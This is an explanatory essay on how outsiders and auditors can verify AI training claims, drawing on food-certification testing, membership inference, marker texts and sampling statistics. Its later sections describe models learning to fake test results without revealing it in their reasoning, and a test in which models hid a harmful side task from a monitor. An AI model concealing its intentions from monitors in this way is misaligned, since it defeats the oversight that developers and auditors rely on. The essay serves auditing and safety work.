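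The check shows that the three reported numbers are consistent, but it doesn't rule out a lot of unreported training. If the chips had averaged 40 percent of the 16-bit limit, DeepSeek could have trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens in the same time without reporting them. A dataset like Books3 is far smaller than that. Two hundred thousand books at 100,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens, or 0.14 percent of DeepSeek's total. Checking quantities of computation can therefore expose a large hidden training run but is nearly useless for finding a small forbidden dataset.

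All three numbers also came from DeepSeek. Constant's acreage was a useful check because he could not easily hide or invent land, and some organic traders now confirm acreage with satellite images. For AI, the independent figures would be chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills. If an auditor found enough electricity use for 10 million chip-hours, they would ask how the other 7 million were used.

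There might be an innocent explanation, because a single training run is only part of the work. DeepSeek put the cost of the run and its later stages at $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the whole cost of creating the model. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the output of another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training was not included in the total. A company can accurately report the chip-hours of its final run and still mislead readers about what it took to make the model, so a claim about computation should state where the counting starts.

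### The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published

In late 2026, two leading companies disclosed pretraining losses, which they had previously kept private. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. It is the logarithm of perplexity. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

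OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants AI developers to use perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards, and he acknowledged that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released his company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

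Each company gave only one number per model, so an outsider can see progress from model to model but not what happened during any one run. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's 13 models for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since, by about 0.156 a year.

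The size of that change has made some people suspicious of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test text. That text came from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code, which could make them look better than they are.

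In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight models himself, using web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, so testing on code may not distort the results much. Ivanov could do this because anyone can download those models. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's or Anthropic's measurements because they have neither the models' weights nor the text the companies tested them on.

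Outsiders also cannot compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported losses, because Anthropic could hardly have tested its models on OpenAI's private code. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but this does not mean Claude is three times better at prediction.

As evidence about how a company trained a model, loss has a larger gap. It doesn't include anything that happened in reinforcement learning. Kaplan gives this as one of his reasons against using loss alone to limit AI development. 机器之心 lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

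| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and also a lower score. If o1 had started from the same pretrained weights as GPT-4o, we would expect their losses to match. The match doesn't prove that they shared weights, but an assessor tracing a model's ancestry could follow it up by asking for the hash of the starting checkpoint.

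If a cap ever depends on pretraining loss, developers may also have a reason to make their loss look high. Kaplan points out that they would lose almost nothing by doing so, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining could be enough. Ivanov gives a more contrived example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable the model may be otherwise.

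The published figures would be stronger evidence if someone else could repeat the measurements. OpenAI could publish a hash of its test text and give an embedded assessor that text, the checkpoints and the scoring code. The assessor could then rerun all 13 measurements and confirm the figures without revealing any of the code. This would establish how well each checkpoint predicts the text, but not what data it learned from.

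Anthropic made a second disclosure at the same time, which a quantity check could test more directly. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. 机器之心 notes that California and New York both use 10²⁶ as the threshold for their strictest rules on AI developers, so a company might be tempted to report a number just below it. There is some evidence against that motive in Anthropic's case, because the company has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

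At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about 81 million chip-hours, though Anthropic's chips are probably faster. An assessor with the schedule of Anthropic's computing clusters could compare the hours assigned to each model with McCandlish's figure. The assessor and Anthropic would first have to agree on what to count, because a total for one training run may leave out much of the computation used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which Kaplan describes as enormous.

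## Testing the finished product for traces of how it was made

Checking a company's records requires the company's cooperation, but a laboratory test requires only the product. Anyone who buys a steak can have it tested for antibiotics. Similarly, anyone with access to a model can test it for signs of what it was trained on.

Testing a finished product can show how it was made if the process leaves a trace in the product, enough of the trace survives until the test, and nothing else could have put it there. Genetic modification easily meets these conditions because every modified soybean carries the altered gene. Letting a hen outdoors for an hour leaves no such trace in her eggs. Antibiotic use falls in between because an animal's body gradually clears the drug.

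### Antibiotics in "antibiotic-free" beef

Meat sold as "raised without antibiotics" costs on average at least 20 percent more than ordinary meat, according to *Animal Agriculture and the Antibiotic Resistance Crisis* (Gillespie, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Farm Forward. To use the label, a company sends the Department of Agriculture a signed affidavit and a description of how it keeps antibiotics away from its animals and how it traces and separates them. The department does not require tests. A rancher with a sick calf can therefore treat it openly and lose the higher price, leave it untreated, or treat it secretly and still sell it under the label.

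Price, Rogers and Lo (2022), in *Policy reforms for antibiotic use claims in livestock*, checked whether treated cattle were reaching this market. Over seven months, they tested urine from cattle at one slaughterhouse for 17 antibiotics that farms commonly add to feed and water. They sampled every lot delivered for the label, but usually tested only two animals from a lot of about 122. They tested 699 animals from 312 lots and 33 feedyards, where cattle are fattened before slaughter. Those lots made up about 12 percent of American production of such beef at the time.

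Fourteen of the 33 feedyards sent at least one animal that tested positive. Three sent several lots in which every sampled animal tested positive, which looks more like routine use than a mistake with one calf. Price told CIDRAP News that the two most common drugs were ones that farms give to whole herds in feed or water (*Testing finds antibiotics in 'Raised Without Antibiotics' cattle*).

About 15 percent of the cattle came from lots with a positive test. This does not mean that 15 percent of the cattle had received antibiotics, since nobody tested most of the animals in those lots. Two tests could also easily miss a few treated animals in the other lots.

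Kevin Lo, one of the study's three authors, runs Food In-Depth, the company that paid for the testing. Because the study recommended more testing, a sceptic might have wanted someone else to repeat it, and the government did. In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it had found antibiotic residues in about 20 percent of its own samples (USDA 2024). Lehotay, Michlig and colleagues (2024) give the details in *Antibiotic Residues in Cattle Reported to Be Raised Without Antibiotics*. Inspectors took liver and kidney samples from 189 animals at 79 slaughterhouses, and laboratory staff tested them for 185 veterinary drugs. They confirmed at least one antibiotic in 37 animals and more than one in 11.

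With a sample this size, the 20 percent figure could be off by about six points either way by chance. Inspectors also took only one to four animals from each slaughterhouse, so the figure may give small plants more weight than their share of the beef supply. Still, two quite different studies found far too many positives to be explained by a few unlucky samples.

The department had been testing nearly 7,000 animals a year for residues long before this, but only to see whether the amounts exceeded safety limits. An amount well below the limit is considered safe to eat but is still evidence that somebody gave the animal a drug. Safety tests on AI models likewise reveal little about the training data.

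### What the regulators did

*Federal inspectors find antibiotics in beef, despite label saying otherwise* (Moran, 2025) reports that the department sent 27 letters to meat producers, including JBS, Cargill and Tyson. The department advised them to find out how the antibiotics had got into the animals, but wrote that it would "not take immediate enforcement action in response to individual test results". The companies' names became public only after Farm Forward obtained the letters under freedom of information law. The department also updated its guideline for companies that use the label. It now recommends routine testing, or certification that includes testing, but requires neither.

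Cargill told Moran there was no evidence that meat with residues above regulatory standards had entered the food supply. That response addresses safety, but the label is about how the animal was raised. JBS replied that the affected product had never reached consumers and that the company had done an audit, but it did not share the results.

Marshall Bartlett, who co-founded a farm and processing house in Mississippi, investigated a positive test for penicillin and shared what he found. He traced it to a nearby producer who had treated an animal and forgotten to tag it. A positive result can therefore show that a label is wrong without showing that anyone lied.

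A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Bartlett pointed out that a single treatment two years before slaughter leaves a very different residue from constant dosing until the last month or two. The test therefore mostly covers the end of the animal's life, although the label applies to all of it. Price said in George Washington University's *Research Shows 'Raised without Antibiotics' Label Claim in Beef Cattle Lacks Integrity* (2022) that most producers "appear to be doing it right". He may well be correct, but a negative urine test at slaughter cannot confirm that an animal received "no antibiotics ever".

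### DNA tests on certified fish

Fish carrying the blue label of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies sustainable fisheries, did much better in tests. Barendse, Roel and colleagues (2019), in *DNA barcoding validates species labelling of certified seafood*, identified the species in 1,402 labelled products from 18 countries and found that 13, or just under 1 percent, were the wrong species. The average mislabelling rate across 51 earlier publications on seafood in general was 30 percent.

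The researchers then followed the records for the 13 products back through the supply chain. In two cases a business had apparently substituted uncertified fish on purpose, and it lost its chain-of-custody certificate, at least temporarily. In most of the other cases the fish was a different certified species, so nobody had an obvious financial reason to cheat. In some, people had probably confused two similar fish when they caught or processed them.

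DNA is a better trace than a drug residue because it is part of the fish and does not wash out after a few weeks, although the researchers had trouble getting good samples from canned tuna. But the DNA test identifies only the species, while the MSC certifies particular fisheries and stocks. A trader who sells cod from an uncertified stock as certified cod will pass the test, even though this is what a buyer of sustainable fish wants to rule out. Barendse and colleagues acknowledge the gap and were trying finer genetic and chemical tests to close it.

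The MSC also funded the study and employed five of its seven authors. The low rate of mislabelling is still encouraging, especially since the MSC combines DNA tests with trace-backs and quantity checks, as its *From Ocean to Plate* explains. The 1 percent figure for fish can't be compared directly with the 20 percent figure for beef, because the fish tests looked for the wrong species while the beef tests looked for a forbidden practice.

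### What a model remembers

Every text in the training data changes a model's weights slightly, but usually nobody can trace the change back to the text. Thousands of web pages explain how to boil an egg, and removing one would make almost no difference to the model. A text leaves a more recognisable trace if it is distinctive and is repeated many times during training. The model may then learn the exact wording, which researchers call memorization.

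The clearest sign that a model was trained on a long passage is that it reproduces the passage word for word. The passage should be hard to guess, and the prompt should not give it away. Suppose a model that had never seen the passage would give each correct next token a probability of one quarter. Its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be 1 in 4⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Luck would not plausibly explain such a match, but the model might have learned the passage from a quotation on another website.

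Models memorize some texts far better than others. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. It had memorized very little of most other books they tested. Failing to extract even a page of one of those books would not show whether Meta had trained the model on that book.

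Other training practices leave vaguer traces. Training with a grader that scores long answers higher will probably make a model wordy, but so will training on long example answers. Filtering training data may leave no trace at all, since a model that was never trained on a file can look just like one that was trained on it once and did not memorize it.

### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

Richard Weiss extracted Anthropic's principles from Claude Opus 4.5. On the day the company released the model in November 2025, he asked it for its system message, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. Claude's answers sometimes mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that models often invent parts of their system messages, so he had Claude generate the section ten times. According to *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), the only difference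 he noticed was one missing parenthetical remark.

The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes how Weiss then reconstructed the whole text by combining outputs from several copies of Claude. The text was about 14,000 tokens long and described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Other users got Claude to produce identical snippets, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* presents as further evidence that the text was real.

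Identical outputs are good evidence of memorization only if the model could have answered differently. Users can often turn off the randomness in a model's answers, and then even an invented document may come out the same ten times. The snippets other people obtained help with this problem. The text was several times longer than the system prompt Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5, so Claude was probably not just copying it from that prompt.

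In early December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and wrote that "we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts. She added that the extracted versions were not always accurate but most were "pretty faithful". In January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which had grown to more than 35,000 tokens.

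Weiss's discovery, made without Anthropic's help, supported the claim that a document very like the one he extracted was in the model's training data. But neither the extraction nor Askell's confirmation shows how much the document changed Claude's behaviour, whether the graders rewarded what it described, or whether Anthropic also trained Claude on other documents that nobody has extracted.

Recitation would also be easy to fake. A company could fine-tune a finished model to recite an admirable set of principles that had played no part in the rest of its training. This probably didn't happen with Opus 4.5, because Anthropic had not published the document and gained little from having Claude recite it imperfectly. The same test would be much weaker on a newer Claude model, because the constitution is now public and the model could have memorized it from web pages.

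### Membership inference

A model cannot reproduce most of the texts it was trained on, but they may leave fainter traces. Membership inference uses such traces to try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise differences in how a first one responded to records it was trained on and to other records. They showed that models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to this attack. One of their datasets contained hospital discharges, so knowing that someone's record was included would reveal that they had been in hospital.

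The simplest test of whether a text was in a language model's training data uses the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text well. The tester picks a threshold and labels any text with a lower loss a "member" of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that are labeled members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that are labeled members.

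A positive result can be strong evidence even when a negative result from the same test is very weak evidence. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and a publisher initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company used its article. A positive result makes the odds 5 to 0.1, which raises that chance to 98 percent. A negative result makes the odds 95 to 99.9, which lowers it only to 49 percent.

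Real tests on large language models are usually weaker than this. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the tests they tried barely beat random guessing in most settings. Large models are typically trained on each text only once or a few times, and ordinary texts share so many phrases that those in the training data are not very different from those outside it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, by Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025), used a method that needs much more computation because it involves training many comparison models. It did better than guessing, but given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it would still have picked the right one less than 70 percent of the time in realistic conditions.

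Similar texts cause false positives too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistook examples similar to the training data for training data. They describe how a company accused of using sensitive data could cast doubt on the accusation in court by running the auditor's own test on similar examples it had never used and showing the judge the false positives.

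### The missing comparison set

An outsider may also be unable to find out a test's false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that measuring it would require training many models on the company's data with the disputed text removed, then counting how often the test still came out positive. An outsider does not have the rest of the data, and training even one more large model would cost too much.

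Researchers therefore compare the disputed text with texts that could not have been in the model's training data, such as articles published after that data was collected. But newer articles mention newer events, and a model may predict the articles less well for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that many tests that had seemed to work mostly failed once researchers removed such differences.

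Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the problem, but then the test only covers articles from around that date. The company might also have collected that newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, and then none of the articles from just before the cutoff would be in the training data.

An author could instead test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published book than to its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a book also changes what appears elsewhere on the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because Wikipedia has articles about him. The test would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novel.

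This argument is strong against an outsider who tests ordinary published text, but weaker against an assessor inside the company. Before training, the company could divide a dataset at random, train on one half and keep the other, which would give the assessor two matching sets to compare. That would help confirm that the company trained on the first half, but it would not help a novelist whose book the company denies using.

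### Marker texts

A data owner can create a fair comparison by publishing something random. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. There are a billion possible numbers, and the newspaper later ranks them by how likely the model finds each one. If the model never saw the article or a copy of it, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top 1,000 is

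1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million.

The newspaper can do this calculation without a second model. If it counts any rank up to k as a positive result and there are N possible markers, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The marker has to be truly random and carry no useful information, so that nobody has a reason to repeat it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues consider this one of three sound ways to prove that a company used someone's data. The other two are watermarking the text and showing that the model reproduces long passages word for word.

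A watermark is somewhat like a marker spread over a whole text. The writer, usually another AI model, slightly favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which the owner of the list can measure. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers who could detect such training with high confidence when as little as 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

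The main weakness of markers is that a model may not memorize them. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues put marker sentences into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, but they could detect longer ones repeated many more times. A company that removes duplicates or random-looking strings from its data would remove many of these markers, possibly without intending to hide anything.

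### Whole datasets and the order of training

Testing many texts together can also help overcome the weakness of membership inference. Suppose a test flags 52 percent of the articles a model was trained on and 50 percent of those it wasn't. The test is useless for a single article. But if the model was trained on all 10,000 articles in a newspaper's archive, the test should flag about 5,200, compared with about 5,000 if the model was trained on none. Chance usually moves the total by only about 50, so a difference of 200 would be convincing.

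That result would be convincing only if the test would flag 50 percent of the newspaper's articles if the model had never seen them. If the newspaper's style makes its articles slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts, the test might flag 52 percent even if the model never saw them. Testing more articles helps detect a weak signal, but it doesn't correct an unfair comparison, so it would make the newspaper more confident in a false accusation.

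Developers already randomise the order of their training data, and models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether one model was derived from another. If the developer shuffled the examples, an unrelated model should not remember the later ones any better. The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from open models with published training orders. In all but six, the correlation between training order and memory was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in a hundred million times.

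Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their method to help developers recognise copies of their models, but an auditor could also use it to check a training record. If a company published a commitment to its shuffled data order before training, the auditor could test whether the final model had memorised later examples more strongly than earlier ones. A made-up order should show no such pattern. The test would not reveal that a pirated dataset had been left out of the record, because the listed examples would still show the pattern.

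### Different data, same weights

Even a more sensitive test could not completely prove that particular data was absent from training, because different training data can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) explores this problem in the case of companies that claim to have removed someone's data from a model.

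A very small model shows how it works. Suppose the model predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight w, which is currently 1, and training reduces the squared error (wx − y)². The slope of that error, which determines how far w moves, is 2x(wx − y). Now compare two possible training examples:

| Training example | Slope of the error | New weight, with a step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 3 | 2 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −4 | 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 |
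| x = 2, y = 3 | 2 × 2 × (2 − 3) = −4 | 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 |

The weight ends up at 1.4 either way, so nobody can tell from it which example the developer used. A developer who trained on the first example could claim to have used the second, and anyone who recomputed the step would get the same weight. Researchers call this forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model owner accused of training on a particular record could respond by constructing a training history that omits it.

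Forging a real model is much harder than this example suggests. A large model has billions of weights, and the replacement data has to move all of them in nearly the same way as the original data did. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes exact forgery, where the replacement data produces an identical update, from approximate forgery, where the update differs slightly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing methods produce only approximate matches, and that a verifier can easily detect the difference. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives mathematical reasons to expect that few examples could stand in for a given one. But it considers only a single forged step, and leaves open whether a forger could let small errors build up and repair them later.

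Research since 2021 suggests that training records are fairly hard to forge with current methods. Forgery would be harder still if a company had to publish a commitment to its data order before training, because it could not search for convenient replacements afterwards. But a test on the finished model does not use the record. If a company claims that it excluded something from training, such a test can at best show that the tester looked for certain traces and did not find them.

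### Which training claims a test can check

| Kind of claim | What could support it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: "We trained on this document" | The model recites a long passage that was not available elsewhere | Seldom anything, since models forget most texts |
| Exclusions: "We did not train on your chats" | Very little, even after many negative tests | The model recognises random markers from the chats |
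| Methods: "We trained the model to follow our principles" | Recitation supports use of the text, but not what the graders rewarded | Little; bad behaviour may only mean that training failed |
| Quantities: "We used 15 trillion tokens" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Claims about quantities are the hardest to check from the finished model because a developer can reach the same ability with more data or better data. An outsider who downloads a model can count its weights but can't determine from the file how many tokens it was trained on.

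Outsiders have the best chance of detecting a false claim when a company says it excluded certain data from training. A business customer that was promised its chats would stay out of training could put 100 random codes into those chats, each repeated many times, and publish a hash of the list. When the next model came out, an embedded assessor could rank the probability the model gave each code against those of other possible codes. Customers often couldn't do this themselves, because many commercial services return only text, not probabilities. If the company kept its promise, about one code should land in the top 1 percent by luck, and the chance of ten or more doing so is less than one in ten million.

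If only one did, the customer would have learned much less. The company might have kept its promise, or it might have removed the codes and trained on the rest of the chats.

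## Random sampling: how many checks it takes to find a violation

Inspectors can rarely check everything. The researchers who tested cattle for antibiotics usually sampled two animals from a lot of about 122. An auditor at an AI company could read only a tiny fraction of the tasks a model attempts during reinforcement learning. The chance of missing a violation depends on how common violations are and how many items the inspector checks.

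### The detection formula

Suppose a share f of the items breaks a rule, and an inspector picks one item at random. The chance that it is clean is 1 − f. The chance that n such picks are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one animal in ten has had antibiotics, two tests will find a treated animal 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of the time.

To find how many checks give a 95 percent chance of detection, set (1 − f)ⁿ to 0.05 and take logarithms:

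n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. A violation that affects 1 percent of items therefore takes about 300 checks to find, and one that affects 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The total number of items hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion items as for a hundred thousand.

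By the same rule, an auditor who finds no violations in 100 checks can say with 95 percent confidence that violations affect less than about 3 percent of the items. This does not establish an exclusion claim such as "we never did this", which requires f to be exactly zero.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random. If the company picks the 100 items, it can pick clean ones. The items must also be fixed before the inspector chooses, or the company could clean up the chosen ones before the inspection. An AI company could publish a commitment to its training record before the auditor draws random numbers. The inspector also has to recognise violations. An inspector who notices only half of the violations they examine needs about twice as many checks.

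### The 5 percent rule for organic farms

Every year, American organic certifiers must test samples from at least 5 percent of the farms and businesses they certify, under eCFR's *Inspection and testing of agricultural products*. This requirement is separate from the one for unannounced visits. A certifier with fewer than 30 clients must test samples from at least one of them. The samples can be soil, water, seeds, plants or finished products, and the certifier pays for the tests. If a test finds a prohibited pesticide at more than 5 percent of the legal limit for ordinary food, nobody may sell that product as organic.

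The rule exists because certifiers were not testing. The National Organic Standards Board's *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2025) reports that government auditors visited four certifiers in 2010 and found that none did periodic residue tests. The certifiers thought the regulations required tests only in certain circumstances. The Department of Agriculture considered minimums as high as 25 percent before settling on 5 percent in a rule that took effect in January 2013 (Federal Register, 2012).

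A percentage is an odd way to set a sample size, because detection depends mostly on the number of checks. A certifier with 40 clients has to test two of them, and one with 2,000 has to test 100. If a tenth of each certifier's clients used a prohibited pesticide, and the tests always detected it, the small certifier would have a 19 percent chance of finding a violator, and the large one would almost certainly find one.

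The rule also sets no maximum time between tests of the same farm. If a certifier picks 5 percent of its clients at random each year, the average wait for a test is 20 years. A farm has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one and a 36 percent chance of going twenty. Tests prompted by suspicion count towards the 5 percent, so a farm that nobody suspects may be even less likely to be tested.

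Certifiers are allowed to choose farms by risk instead of at random. In late 2025 a subcommittee of the National Organic Standards Board, which advises the US Department of Agriculture, was leaning towards requiring them to choose by risk. Some people had told the subcommittee that current testing rarely finds anything. By spring 2026 it had a proposal to update the rule, on which the Organic Trade Association commented.

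Suppose a certifier has 1,000 farms as clients. A hundred of them look risky, and 20 percent of those cheat, compared with 1 percent of the other 900. That makes 29 cheating farms. Fifty random tests would reach one or two of them on average, while fifty tests of risky farms would reach ten. But the certifier would never test the nine cheating farms that look safe. It would also lose its estimate of how common cheating is, since 20 percent of the tested farms would fail when the true rate was 2.9 percent. Testing 40 risky farms and 10 random ones would keep most of the benefit and leave every farm with some chance of a test.

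Certifiers who can choose whom to test can also choose the clients who are cheaper to test. A client told the board that records released under freedom of information law showed his certifier had tested only domestic clients. The board suggests this may have saved money on travel. Testing only domestic clients would be a poor way to look for fraud, given the grain falsely sold as organic that came in through Turkey.

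### Why companies try not to grade the chain of thought

The same arithmetic applies to the claim by Anthropic and OpenAI that they try to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

They do this because models often write down what they are about to do. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating in a more advanced model's coding work. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the advanced model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

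Grading this text could ruin it as evidence. Suppose a model writes "I can't fix this bug, so I'll fake the test result", and a grader that reads the sentence gives a low score. The model can then raise its score either by no longer faking results or by faking them without writing about it. Training might produce either habit, and in the second case a monitor would see nothing wrong.

A model's chain of thought is imperfect evidence even if it wasn't graded in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning completely and accurately. But models often reveal enough to be worth monitoring, and companies want to keep it that way. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on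 the chain of thought.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's next system card, from February 2026, reported an exception. A technical error had let the chain of thought influence the reward in less than 0.01 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

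In April, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. The code that calculated the reward could see the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview. This happened only in office work, a small set of science and mathematics problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gives the figure of 8 percent for all three models. The February card had therefore reported a tiny error in Opus 4.6 and missed one roughly 800 times as large.

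The problem continued for some time. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about the errors cites 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reported about 0.1 percent for Opus 4.8. Where Anthropic discloses these errors, it does not explain who found them or how.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research speculates that many groups may have been building training tasks in parallel, any of which could make the mistake, with nobody responsible for checking them all. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work. It also praises Anthropic's openness and notes that the company did not rely much on the chain of thought in its case for the model's safety.

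### Did the exposure change the models?

Even when a grader had access to the model's reasoning, the reasoning may not have affected the scores. In a comment on Redwood's post, one reader argued that a grader for office work would check only whether the model had finished the task, and so would have ignored the reasoning. Another replied that a grader might well mark down a model that said it intended to cheat. Anthropic gives the second view some support. It says that preference models, which judge answers more broadly, were given the reasoning in some cases, and that this would have applied some supervision to it. The company does not know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview.

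In one test, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5's reasoning revealed the side task 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Opus 4.6. The accidental grading might have contributed to the drop, but Anthropic suggests that training Opus 4.6 on reasoning text written by earlier models is another possible cause.

Anthropic also measured how well its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as not to mention a certain word. A model that is good at this might be better at hiding things. The ability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which both had the larger error, and then declined. But the decline included Opus 4.7, whose exposure was nearly as high, so something else must also have affected the scores. Without that result, the pattern would look like fairly good evidence of harm.

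### OpenAI's error

OpenAI found its own error by building a system that automatically detects when a grader can see the chain of thought and running it on past training runs. This had happened with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the discovery and examines OpenAI's account of it.

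Shortly before, Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Redwood had good reasons to think so, because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave and it had heard that people at the company were working hard on the problem, but neither observation could rule out an error in 1.5 percent of episodes.

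### What 100 checks would have found

Redwood suggests that someone at Anthropic could have looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. The formula gives the chance that this check would have exposed each error.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random checks find it | Checks for 95 percent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 38 |
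| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 10% | 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 1% | 30,000 |

A hundred checks would miss the 8 percent fault only about once in 4,000 tries. They would miss the 1.5 percent fault 22 percent of the time, which is too often, but another hundred checks would cut that to about 5 percent. They would almost never find the smallest fault. Anthropic reported its rate as less than 0.01 percent, so it would be a little harder to find than the last row suggests.

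These figures assume that the person checking knows what to look for. Redwood points out that the 100 checks would have worked only if someone had told the inspector that graders were not supposed to see the chain of thought. An inspector asked to look for wrong answers might read all 100 examples, see the chain of thought in eight of them and not realize that this was a violation.

Redwood also proposes a more direct test, which is to take a random episode, change only the reasoning text, and have the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. A program can do this thousands of times, so 3,000 checks need not take 3,000 hours of reading. If a check needs few enough resources, as OpenAI's scan apparently did, a company can run it on everything. An outside auditor would then use random sampling to check that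 the scan works.

### Errors that cluster

Anthropic's larger error affected only three kinds of task. That doesn't change the formula if the auditor draws every episode separately at random from the whole run, but it matters a great deal if the auditor saves effort by picking a few kinds of task and reading several episodes of each.

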